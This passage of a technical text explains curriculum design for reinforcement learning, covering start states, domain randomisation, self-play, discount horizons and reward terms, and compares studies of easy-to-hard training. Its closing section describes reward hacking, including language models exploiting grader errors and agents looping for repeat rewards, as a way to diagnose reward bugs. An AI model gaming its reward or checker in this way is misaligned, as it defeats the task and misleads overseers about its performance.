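A team can also keep the task the same and change the conditions of practice by starting attempts nearer the goal, varying the environment, choosing the opponents, lengthening the horizon or adjusting the reward terms. Each of these curricula needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. Moving too late wastes rollouts on conditions the policy has mastered, and moving too early leaves it with no successes to learn from.

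### Start states

Long tasks are hard to learn from the first step because small errors compound. If a task takes 50 steps and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes 0.5% of its attempts. Starting ten steps from the end, it completes 35%. A *reverse curriculum* begins with states close to success and moves the start backwards as the policy improves. If practice raises accuracy on the last ten steps to 99%, the policy completes 32% of attempts that start twenty steps from the end, compared with 12% without that practice.

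One simple rule is to move the start back when the pass rate from the current start exceeds 80% over a few hundred attempts, and forward if it falls below 20%. Start states can come from recorded demonstrations, the policy's own successful rollouts, or a simulator that can build any position.

For a language model, start states can come from a worked solution. The prompt includes all but the last few lines of the solution, the model writes the rest, and a checker grades the final answer, so the intermediate steps need no labels. Under GRPO, every answer in a group must start from the same point. Suppose that in a group of four, two answers start near the end of the solution and pass, while the other two start from the problem alone and fail. The two that passed get an advantage of +1 because their start was easier, regardless of the quality of their text.

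In some games, policies rarely reach late positions. In the puzzle 2048, the player merges numbered tiles, and each move adds a new tile worth 2.2 on average (usually a 2, sometimes a 4). Building a 65,536 tile therefore takes about 29,800 moves, and a policy that usually loses earlier gets almost no practice at the end of the game. Starting with a 32,768 tile on the board halves the number of moves, and adding several more large tiles shortens the game further. But staged boards may contain arrangements that never arise in normal play, so some rollouts should always begin from the normal start, and only those measure progress on the real task.

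OpenAI Five used a version of this idea without stages. Early in training, the heroes couldn't beat Roshan, a powerful neutral creature in Dota 2, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned to stay away. Berner and colleagues therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value. If the draws are uniform, Roshan has at most a tenth of its full health in one game in ten, and even weak heroes can kill it. This method doesn't require anyone to decide when to move to a harder stage, but the policy keeps training on easy versions after they have stopped being useful.

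### Environment settings

A policy trained in simulation often fails on a real robot because friction, weights and delays differ from the simulated ones. *Domain randomisation* trains the policy on a range of values for each setting, so that the real values are more likely to fall within its experience. Engineers used to choose the ranges by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

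1. Each setting $\lambda_i$, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$. Both ends start at a value calibrated on the real robot, so there is only one environment.
2. In ordinary rollouts, the system draws every setting uniformly from its range.
3. With probability $p_b$, the system tests a boundary instead. It picks one setting at random, fixes it at the top or bottom of its range and draws the others as usual. It then records how many goals the policy reached.
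4. Once a boundary has $m$ results, the system averages them and clears the record. If the average is at least $t_H$, the boundary moves outwards by a step $\Delta$. If it is at most $t_L$, the boundary moves inwards by the same amount. Between the two thresholds, it stays where it is.

The published pseudocode adds $\Delta$ to the boundary when performance is good. For a lower boundary, an implementation has to subtract $\Delta$ instead, or good performance will narrow the range.

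Testing adds little computation because the rollouts used to test the policy also go into its training data. But with 30 settings, each with an upper and a lower boundary, and 100 results per boundary, testing every boundary once takes 6,000 rollouts. The rule also holds only one setting at its boundary at a time, so it can widen two ranges when the policy can handle either extreme alone but not both together.

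Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with hand-chosen ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ends after 50 successes in a row, a drop or a time-out. They measured the breadth of training by averaging the logarithms of the ranges' widths, which the table converts to a geometric mean width. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Training | Mean width of ranges | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
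|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 13.8 days | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| ADR, 4.4 days | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR, 13.8 days | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR, longer run with more computing | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The two 13.8-day policies differ only in their training environments, so comparing them is fair, although each robot figure comes from only ten trials. The other ADR policies differ in both the width of their ranges and the amount of training, so the two effects can't be separated using this table. The simulation scores were measured on the hand-chosen ranges. The policy trained on those ranges scored slightly higher in simulation than the 13.8-day ADR policy but did far worse on the robot.

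To test whether wide ranges would be enough without gradual widening, the researchers took the ranges ADR had reached at four points and trained new policies from scratch on each set, holding the ranges fixed. A new ADR run reached high performance in simulation much faster than any of these policies, and policies with wider fixed ranges trained more slowly.

ADR can't vary an effect that the simulator doesn't model. To cover such effects, Akkaya and colleagues used a network with random weights, redrawn for every episode, to disturb the hand's movements and push the cube. ADR controlled the strength of these disturbances. In simulation, this worked better than training an adversary to oppose the policy. They attributed this to the greater variety of disturbances.

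OpenAI reports that its first Dota agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but became confused against humans. The team then randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began beating humans. Later, when a test player kept beating the one-against-one bot, the team increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. These are before-and-after accounts without a control run.

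Berner and colleagues tested one of OpenAI's later additions, lane assignments, against a control run. The five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, which gained them short-term rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers assigned each hero to a random subset of lanes and penalised it for leaving them until a random point in the game. The penalty was 0.15 per second, so a hero lost 9 in reward for a minute outside its assigned lanes, compared with the 5 it gained for winning the game. The assignments provided little benefit over the control run.

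### Opponents

In *self-play*, the policy competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and no one has to set the difficulty. But the policy only has to beat its current opponent, so it can cycle through strategies without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that mostly plays rock loses to a successor that mostly plays paper, which loses to one that mostly plays scissors, which loses to rock again. Berner and colleagues describe a related failure in Dota, *strategy collapse*, in which a policy that faces only its latest version needs a narrow set of strategies and forgets how to play against others.

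OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its games against the current policy and 20% against past versions. Every ten iterations, the system added the current policy to the pool of past versions. Version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the system drew it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. A new version entered with the highest score in the pool. If the current policy beat an old version, the old version's score fell:

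$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta = 0.01$. If the old version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each version plays. A version that the system rarely draws loses more points per defeat, so two versions that lose the same share of their games fall at the same average rate. After 20,000 games against a pool of 100 past versions, the score of a version that always loses has dropped by about 2, and the score of one that loses half its games has dropped by about 1. If their scores were equal before, the system is now 2.7 times as likely to draw the stronger version, so the policy plays more of its games against opponents that can still beat it.

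Berner and colleagues give no results for other proportions, so 80/20 is a setting that worked, not a measured optimum.

Self-play also makes the reward curve uninformative. A policy wins half its games against itself no matter how good it gets. Because OpenAI Five's designers also subtracted the enemies' average reward, the mean reward over both teams was always zero. They measured progress by playing the policy against a pool of 83 fixed reference agents.

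### Discount horizon and answer length

OpenAI reports that one training run raised the discount factor $\gamma$ gradually from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that the policy looked further ahead. A reward $n$ steps away counts for $\gamma^n$ of its value, so the delay at which it counts for half is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}.$$

The half-life is 346 steps for $\gamma = 0.998$ and 2,310 steps for $\gamma = 0.9997$. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds. The half-lives are therefore 46 seconds and just over five minutes. A reward ten minutes away counted for about 0.0001 of its value at the start of this schedule and 0.26 at the end.

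A short horizon makes learning easier because fewer unrelated events count toward each return. A policy that is just learning to hit a unit gets a clearer signal from the next minute than from the next ten. However, a short horizon also makes the policy ignore plans that take longer to produce reward.

Berner and colleagues measure the horizon as $H = T/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the length of a step. $H$ is about 1.44 times the delay at which discounting halves a reward's weight. In the ten-month run that beat the world champions, $H$ rose from 60 to 840 seconds, so that delay rose from about 42 seconds to nearly ten minutes. To test the effect, they continued training an agent from a horizon of 180 seconds with several other horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains diminished. The experiment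 supports lengthening the horizon of a skilled policy, but doesn't test whether an agent needs a short one early in training.

Language-model runs usually keep $\gamma$ at 1. As Yang and colleagues explain, an episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, so the limit on answer length serves as the horizon. When R1-Zero's limit doubled late in training, the maximum output per training step rose from 16.8 million tokens to 33.6 million. A lower limit early in training, while answers are still short, saves much of that computation.

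If the token limit stays low for too long, it acts as a hidden penalty on length. Suppose it cuts off 40% of the answers to a problem, and half of those would have ended correctly. The recorded pass rate is then 20 percentage points too low, and each unfinished answer gets the same advantage as a wrong one. A reasonable rule is to track the share of answers that reach the limit and let a sample continue past it. If many of the continued answers turn out correct, the team should raise the limit. If the continuations only repeat earlier text, a higher limit won't help.

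Robots can need the opposite order. Akkaya and colleagues gave their Rubik's Cube policy 800 steps to reach each goal, but 1,600 when training from scratch, presumably because an untrained policy would otherwise run out of time on nearly every attempt.

### Reward terms

The five heroes in OpenAI Five each earned their own reward, and a parameter called *team spirit*, $\tau$, set how much they shared. If hero $i$ earns a raw reward $\rho_i$ and the team's mean is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

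$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

If one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, then at $\tau = 0.3$ that hero receives 3.8 and each of the others receives 0.3. At $\tau = 1$ all five receive 1. The total is 5 in every case.

The designers ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$, because only the team can win. Suppose a hero can give up 2 so that a teammate gains 5. The hero's own reward changes by $-2 + 2.6\tau$, so the sacrifice pays only when team spirit is above 0.77. But sharing also adds noise, because each hero's reward then depends on what four others happen to be doing. As a rough model, suppose an action affects only its own hero's raw reward, and the five raw rewards vary independently by equal amounts. Compared with $\tau = 0$, detecting the action's effect takes

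$$1 + \frac{0.16\,\tau^2}{(1-0.8\,\tau)^2}$$

times as much data. This is 1.02 at $\tau = 0.3$, 1.8 at 0.8 and 5 at 1, so most of the cost comes from the last part of the increase.

Small experiments by Berner and colleagues are consistent with this for early training. Policies learned fastest with a team spirit of 0 at first, and with 0.5 once they were somewhat better. The experiments ended too early to test the expectation that 1 would eventually be best. OpenAI's 2018 account describes team spirit rising from 0 to 1, while the later paper gives a range of 0.3 to 1 for the full run.

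A team can phase out a shaping term in a similar way, by multiplying it by a weight $w$ that falls from 1 to 0. The best behaviour may change abruptly even if $w$ falls smoothly. In the earlier example of a detour past a milestone bonus, the direct route is worth 9.0 and the detour $8.2 + 1.8w$, so the detour is better until $w$ falls below 0.48. By then the policy may have practised the detour so thoroughly that it never tries the direct route and can't discover that it is now better. A potential-based term avoids this problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged at every fixed weight.

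The policy must be able to learn from the outcome reward before the shaping term is removed. If the policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, 81% of groups of sixteen contain both successes and failures, which is probably enough to start fading the shaping term. The team can then lower the shaping weight $w$ in small steps while the success rate holds, and raise it again if the rate drops. It should track the success rate alone, because the total reward will fall as the shaping term shrinks. Fading isn't always necessary, and OpenAI Five kept its shaping terms throughout training.

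### Moving between stages

A new stage can suddenly make the value network's predictions wrong. Suppose a policy earns a steady reward of 1 per step. With discount factor $\gamma$, its expected return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 500 at $\gamma = 0.998$ and 3,333 at $\gamma = 0.9997$. If the team raises $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997 all at once, the value network still predicts 500, and an advantage based on the full return is about +2,833 for every action, even bad ones. Training then reinforces whatever the policy does until the predictions adjust. PPO implementations usually reduce the error by using the network's own predictions for distant rewards. GRPO has no value network, so it avoids the problem as long as all the answers in a group come from the same stage.

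Berner and colleagues made such changes gradually. During the original run, they looked for plateaus in improvement and then adjusted the settings, sometimes reversing a change that hadn't worked. Afterwards they trained a second agent, called Rerun, on the final version of the game and code, with a simpler schedule. Each change took one to two days to phase in:

| Start of change | TrueSkill | Setting | From | To |
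|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 13 | 210 | Team spirit | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Day 20 | 232 | Horizon | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Day 33 | 245 | Bonus for varied actions | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Day 42 | 258 | Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |

Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a drop. Berner and colleagues call the schedule far from optimised.

The team also had to introduce new game features carefully. "Buyback" lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. A script controlled it at first, and when the team handed it to the policy in a single step, the policy used it worse than the script had. The policy then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both allies and enemies used buyback badly, and its overall skill dropped significantly. Where possible, the team instead slowly raised the share of training games with a new feature from 0% to 100%.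 If the policy's TrueSkill rating fell along the way, they went back and raised the share more slowly. This rule can be used in any curriculum with an independent measure of skill.

Training introduced the game's mechanics to OpenAI Five in stages, but its designers write that these "were not introduced gradually in an effort to build a perfect curriculum". They followed ordinary engineering practice, starting with a simple system and adding parts as they built them. To keep the policy's skills through these changes, they used surgery, a set of techniques for altering a running model. Rerun, an agent trained only in the final environment, won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five, so the long sequence of additions was not necessary for reaching that level.

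The order did matter for one item, the Divine Rapier, which a hero drops on dying and anyone, friend or enemy, can pick up. In Rerun, reward and TrueSkill fell as the heroes began to use it. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, TrueSkill kept improving. The original run had shown no such effect, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because the item became available only after team spirit reached 1. They suggest, but did not test, that a valuable item changing hands makes rewards more variable, so the value network can't learn to predict them reliably.

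## Measuring whether a curriculum helps

A training run that succeeds with a curriculum might have done as well without one. Sullivan (2025), in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, notes that major projects on StarCraft 2, Dota 2, Minecraft and Gran Turismo all used curricula, but that researchers have rarely studied curricula systematically outside toy environments. He built a general curriculum learning library and used it to evaluate popular automatic methods in more complex games, including NetHack and Neural MMO.

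Arguments for curricula often conflate three claims. The first is that training on tasks in order of difficulty helps the policy learn. The second is that dropping tasks that give no update saves compute. The third is that a policy that solves none of its target tasks needs easier ones to start learning. A single curriculum can have all three effects, so a test has to separate them.

### A fair comparison

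The natural baseline is uniform random sampling from the same pool of tasks. If the curriculum includes easy tasks that the baseline lacks, the comparison measures the value of those tasks, not their order. Even with the same pool, a schedule can change how often each difficulty level appears. To isolate the effect of order, a team needs another run that uses the curriculum's samples in shuffled order.

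All the runs should have the same total compute, including rollouts spent on estimating difficulty, groups the sampler discards and trial runs for tuning the schedule. Estimating difficulty can take a lot of compute. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) sorted 5,000 algebra problems by having a model answer each one 20 times, which takes 100,000 answers. Training then used 12,800 samples. Even if every sample was a separate prompt with its own group of eight answers, training generated only about 102,400 answers, so the sorting roughly doubled the number of answers generated. The researchers matched the methods on training samples alone, which left the sorting out of the comparison.

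Runs that differ only in their random seed end with different scores. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points and must exceed about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs per method, 1.9 points is enough.

The evaluation set has to stay fixed, because the average training reward changes whenever the sampler changes the mix of tasks. Separate scores for each difficulty level show whether gains on hard tasks came with losses on easy ones. The team should tune the schedule on different problems from those used for the reported scores. Otherwise, the reported score will tend to be too high. If three schedules are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will average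 1.7 points above the true level.

Scale is the hardest condition to match. Parashar and colleagues' runs took 16 to 18 hours on up to three GPUs, or at most 54 GPU-hours. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, some design choices became unstable only after thousands of GPU-hours. A small test can rule out a poor schedule with little compute, but it can't establish that a schedule that works well will keep working at larger scale.

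### Easy-to-hard order

Parashar and colleagues' method, E2H Reasoner, sorts tasks into $K$ levels and gradually shifts the sampling probabilities from easy to hard. At step $t$ of $T$, the Gaussian version gives level $k$ a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t - (k-1))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}(K-1),$$

and scales the weights to add up to 1. A larger $\sigma$ mixes more levels at once, and a smaller $\beta$ moves past the easy levels sooner. With four levels, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.75$, the easiest level supplies 69% of samples at the start, 4% after a tenth of training and 0.2% halfway through. A simpler cosine version fades more slowly. It draws 50% of samples from the easiest level at the start, 49% after a tenth of training and 25% halfway through.

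The researchers trained three models with GRPO and averaged the results over three seeds. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange a set of blocks, and the training tasks took one, two, four or six moves. In Countdown, it combines two to five given numbers to reach a target. MATH is a collection of school mathematics problems, and the researchers trained on levels 1 to 4. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the hardest training level.

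| Model | Task | Hard tasks only | All levels, random order | Cosine schedule | Gaussian schedule, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Blocksworld | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 18.1 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 38.2 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Blocksworld | 0.0 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Countdown | 9.7 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
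| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 7.5 | 22.0 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Blocksworld | 72.4 | 38.3 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Countdown | 27.7 | 41.7 | 35.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MATH | 58.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 58.2 |

The Gaussian schedule beat random order in eight of the nine rows. On tasks harder than any in training, such as eight-move plans, it won in all nine. The largest relative gain was in Countdown with six numbers, where Llama's success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.3%.

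These figures come from the best of three settings of $\beta$ and $\sigma$. With the smallest model on six-move Blocksworld plans, the three settings reached 32.9%, 10.5% and 2.0%, and the last two did worse than random order. The paper gives two values for the random baseline on those plans, 21.1% and 26.3%, and using the higher one would cut the apparent gain by nearly half.

The cosine schedule tests the effect of order more cleanly because, over a whole run, it draws equally from all four levels, as random sampling does. It beat random order in four rows and lost in five. In three of the losses, it solved no hard tasks, while random order solved 21%, 39% and 48% of them. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the policy spends too long on easy tasks, where reward is plentiful, and learns habits that fail on hard ones. They conclude that easy tasks are useful early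 but must be phased out quickly when rewards on the hard tasks are rare. On MATH, where the models could already solve some problems at every level, phasing out easy tasks slowly did no harm.

The Gaussian schedule changed the mix of tasks as well as their order. In one setting, it drew 1,628 samples from the easiest Blocksworld level and 4,595 from the four-move level, compared with 3,200 each under random sampling. Without a run on the same samples in shuffled order, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the order.

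Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than direct training on the hard task, but the proof depends on an assumption about how many samples direct training needs. In their example, each of three stages takes 1.96 times as many samples as the one before, so the whole curriculum takes $1 + 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.77$ times as many as the last stage. They assume that direct training takes 1.8 times as many as the last stage, slightly more than the curriculum. If it took 1.7 times as many, direct training would need fewer samples than the curriculum.

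Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent advantage for any ordering. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, including the Llama model in the table above, on three kinds of synthetic problem:

- chains of arithmetic, with one to five steps in training and six to 18 in the harder test;
- sums of two to ten quantities in training and 11 to 19 in the test;
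- puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with three to six people in training and seven to ten in the test.

They compared random order with four fixed schedules. Two presented one level at a time, from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The other two started at one end of the difficulty range and added levels until all were included. Every method used the same number of updates, on about 49,000 training samples for the chains, 41,000 for the sums and 10,000 for the puzzles. The table shows the percentage of the hardest test problems solved after GRPO training in random order and after GRPO training one level at a time from easy to hard.

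| Test problems | Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11 to 18 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Chains of 11 to 18 steps | Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Chains of 11 to 18 steps | Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Chains of 11 to 18 steps | Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Sums of 16 to 19 quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Sums of 16 to 19 quantities | Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 87 | 85 |
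| Sums of 16 to 19 quantities | Qwen3 0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training improved these scores by 6 to 77 points, while the order changed them by at most 2. The order also had little effect on the length of the models' answers. The researchers also found no consistent benefit with PPO or with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

This comparison also has gaps. The error bars come from resampling the test results, so they omit variation between training runs, although a large benefit would be hard to miss across so many models and tasks. The schedules were fixed in advance, and none faded out easy tasks as fast as E2H Reasoner's best Blocksworld setting. Mordig and colleagues also warn that training order might affect the speed of learning more than the final score. They plotted accuracy during training for two model-task pairs and saw no consistent difference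 there.

The models' starting ability may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 39% of five-step chains and 4% of ten-quantity sums, the hardest levels it would practise, so random batches gave it useful updates from the beginning. In Blocksworld, the smallest Qwen model initially solved 4% of one-move plans and none of the longer ones, so it learned nothing from most of a random batch.

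Whether a curriculum helps may also depend on how much practice at one difficulty level improves performance at another. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on worked solutions under three schedules: easy to hard, random, and a mixture that replaced half of each easy-to-hard stage with random samples. They used no reinforcement learning in these tests.

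| Task | Test problems | Easy to hard | Mixture | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1,000 | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (arithmetic reasoning) | 200 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| KodCode (programming) | 200 | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Each schedule won once, but the test sets for iGSM and KodCode are too small to establish a winner. If the scores are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than any gap in those rows. In Sudoku, the easy-to-hard schedule beat random order by 4.1 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

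To explain the differences, Ding and Ye measure how much an update on one level helps another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on level $i$. For a small step, training on level $j$ lowers the loss on level $i$ by an amount proportional to $g_i \cdot g_j$. Dividing by the effect of training on level $i$ itself gives the *relative transfer*:

$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}.$$

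If $g_{\text{easy}} = (2, 0)$ and $g_{\text{hard}} = (1, 1)$, the transfer from hard to easy is $2/4 = 0.5$, so a hard example helps on easy tasks half as much as an easy example would. If $g_{\text{hard}} = (-1, 2)$, the transfer is $-0.5$, and practising hard tasks makes the policy worse at easy ones.

Ding and Ye found strong transfer from the hardest level to easier ones in Sudoku, but much weaker transfer in the other two tasks. Strong transfer explains why a policy can end training on hard puzzles without forgetting easy ones, but not why that order should work better than a random one. Forgetting does occur in reinforcement learning. When Parashar and colleagues trained the smallest model on one level after another, it solved 31.5% of five-number Countdown problems, compared with 18.1% after training in random order, but only 57.7% of two-number problems, compared with 96.1%.

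A sampler that adjusted the mix according to measured transfer beat all three fixed schedules, scoring 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%. It would need changes for reinforcement learning, because when every attempt at a level fails, that level's policy gradient is zero and the transfer formula divides by zero. The measure is therefore unavailable for the levels where a team most needs guidance.

In games and robotics, the evidence on gradual change is also mixed. Akkaya and colleagues' robot-hand policies learned faster when environment ranges widened as the policy improved than when they were wide from the start. But Berner and colleagues' Rerun agent matched OpenAI Five without introducing game mechanics gradually. Overall, order sometimes helps and sometimes does serious harm, and random sampling is a strong enough baseline that a schedule should have to beat it before a team adopts it.

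### Dropping tasks that give no update

A sampler can drop a task before or after the policy attempts it. Dropping it beforehand saves the rollouts but requires predicting the pass rate. Discarding a uniform group afterwards, as dynamic sampling does, saves only the update computation, since the answers have already been generated. In the earlier example, where 60% of groups were uniform, filling each batch took 2.5 times as many answers. Such a run saves generation only if it reaches the target score in fewer than 40% as many updates as a run without filtering. A team should therefore plot accuracy against the total number of answers generated as well as the number of updates.

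Dynamic sampling can improve the final score, as *DAPO*'s eight-point gain on AIME showed, but McKenzie and colleagues found that it lengthened training. Parashar and colleagues also tested DAPO in place of plain GRPO. With the smallest model, success on four-move Blocksworld plans rose from 83% to 89% under random order and from 16% to 96% under the cosine schedule. Presumably dynamic sampling removed easy plans once the policy had mastered them, which had much the same effect as fading them out faster. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways too, so dynamic sampling may not account for the whole gain.

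Some teams go further and drop tasks that the policy rarely solves. Updates from these tasks can be harmful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker supplies the reward. The researchers grouped mathematics problems by the number of successes in eight attempts, then trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each group. Medium problems produced the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set.

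They then trained the smaller model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each difficulty level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Hard problems had widely varying effects, and some left the model worse than before training. In the harmful cases, they found that the model had received rewards for bad solutions. In one geometry problem, the checker accepted the answer 40 with no reasoning. Other cases involved misread questions, calculation errors and inconsistent answer formats. GRPO strongly reinforces such lucky guesses because it gives a large advantage to the only accepted answer in a group of samples. The reward on a hard problem can therefore rise while the model learns to guess or to exploit a checker error, so a higher training reward alone does not show that a curriculum helps.

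Removing every hard problem would also discard useful ones. The researchers found that performance almost always improved as they expanded the training set from problems solved within two attempts to those solved within four and then eight. Even a filter that allows eight attempts excludes some solvable problems.

The evidence that dropping tasks that give no update improves training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves compute. Whether to drop rarely solved tasks is a separate decision that depends on how the grader scores lucky answers.

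### When the policy needs easier tasks

Parashar and colleagues tested whether easy tasks were necessary by varying the training pool while keeping the order random. The smallest model solved no six-move Blocksworld plans after training on those alone. Adding four-move plans, and then two-move plans, left its six-move score at zero. Adding one-move plans as well raised that score to 21%, even though six-move plans now made up only a quarter of the samples. Random order was enough, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment, so the policy needed access to easier tasks but didn't need a schedule.

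A very low starting score doesn't always create this need. The same model began with 0.1% success on five-number Countdown problems and reached 18.1% by practising only those, the same score as when it practised all four levels. For the larger Qwen model, including easy tasks made the results worse. It started at 1% on six-move plans and reached 72% by practising them alone, compared with 38% for the random mixture and 53% for the best Gaussian schedule. On eight-move plans, which it never practised, it reached 48%, compared with 15% for the random mixture and 23% for the Gaussian schedule.

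Llama 3.2 3B also started at 1% on six-move plans, but its score fell to zero after training on those plans alone. The starting scores were measured by always taking the most probable next token, whereas training samples more varied answers, so two models with the same starting score may succeed at different rates in training. A team can measure the pass rate under the training run's sampling settings, then try a short run on the hard tasks alone before adding easier ones.

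## How reward bugs appear in learned behaviour

Tests before training miss some faults in the reward, and no curriculum can correct them. The first evidence of such a fault is often odd behaviour by the policy. Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking in language models by what the policy exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in its reasoning, the grader, or the files and tools around the task. An engineer watching a run usually doesn't yet know what the policy is exploiting and has to work back from the behaviour to the bug.

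### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

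The targets worked like a shaping term, marking the route for a player who wanted to finish. But they reappeared after the boat hit them, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly. Suppose completing the course takes two minutes and yields 1,000 points. Circling past three 30-point targets every ten seconds yields 1,080 points in the same time, and the boat can keep circling. The bicycle rider in the earlier section went in circles for the same reason.

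Nothing in the CoastRunners code was broken. A graph of the score would have shown a successful run, but the share of races finished would have exposed the problem. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, list similar cases from other research. In three Atari games, agents looped through a poor route that gave a small reward on every pass. In Pong, an agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

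### Dragging an episode out or cutting it short

A reward that accumulates with time can make the length of an episode matter more than its outcome, as with the robot arm that earned more by holding its block for 400 steps than by putting it on the shelf. A penalty for every step creates the opposite problem. If success is worth 10, each step subtracts 0.1 and an attempt takes 50 steps, then success earns 5, failure earns −5 and quitting immediately earns 0. Attempting the task is then better than quitting only if the policy succeeds more than half the time. A new policy that succeeds in 20% of attempts averages −3 per attempt, so it learns to quit before it has a chance to improve.

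Pan and colleagues found agents that dragged out episodes in Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They rewarded the agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on. The stationary plane met no enemies and didn't need to shoot, so the agent earned a high reward.

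### Avoiding a wrongly penalised event

A bug in OpenAI Five gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, an ordinary sign of progress. Training with this penalty could teach a policy to stop gathering experience at level 24, or to end the game before any hero reaches level 25. OpenAI doesn't report whether either happened.

At the time, the team won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team at the 99th. OpenAI concluded that a system can "beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs".

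Several factors could explain why the bug did so little visible damage. The penalty applied to one event, and the other terms still rewarded good play. By then OpenAI was also using a discount factor of 0.9997, which reduces the weight of an event 30 minutes away to about 1.7%, so the penalty barely affected decisions early in a long game. And winning a match shows only that the policy played better than its opponents; it might have won more easily without the bug.

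The usual measurements would not have revealed the bug either. In self-play, both sides avoid level 25 equally, so neither gains an advantage. The mean reward over both teams stayed at zero with or without the penalty. Counting how many heroes finished at each level would have been more informative, because an unusual number at level 24 would have pointed to the fault.

OpenAI published a chart comparing this code with a corrected version, but that version also fixed other bugs, including rare crashes. The comparison therefore can't show how much the level-25 penalty reduced skill.

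### Pursuing the opposite of the goal

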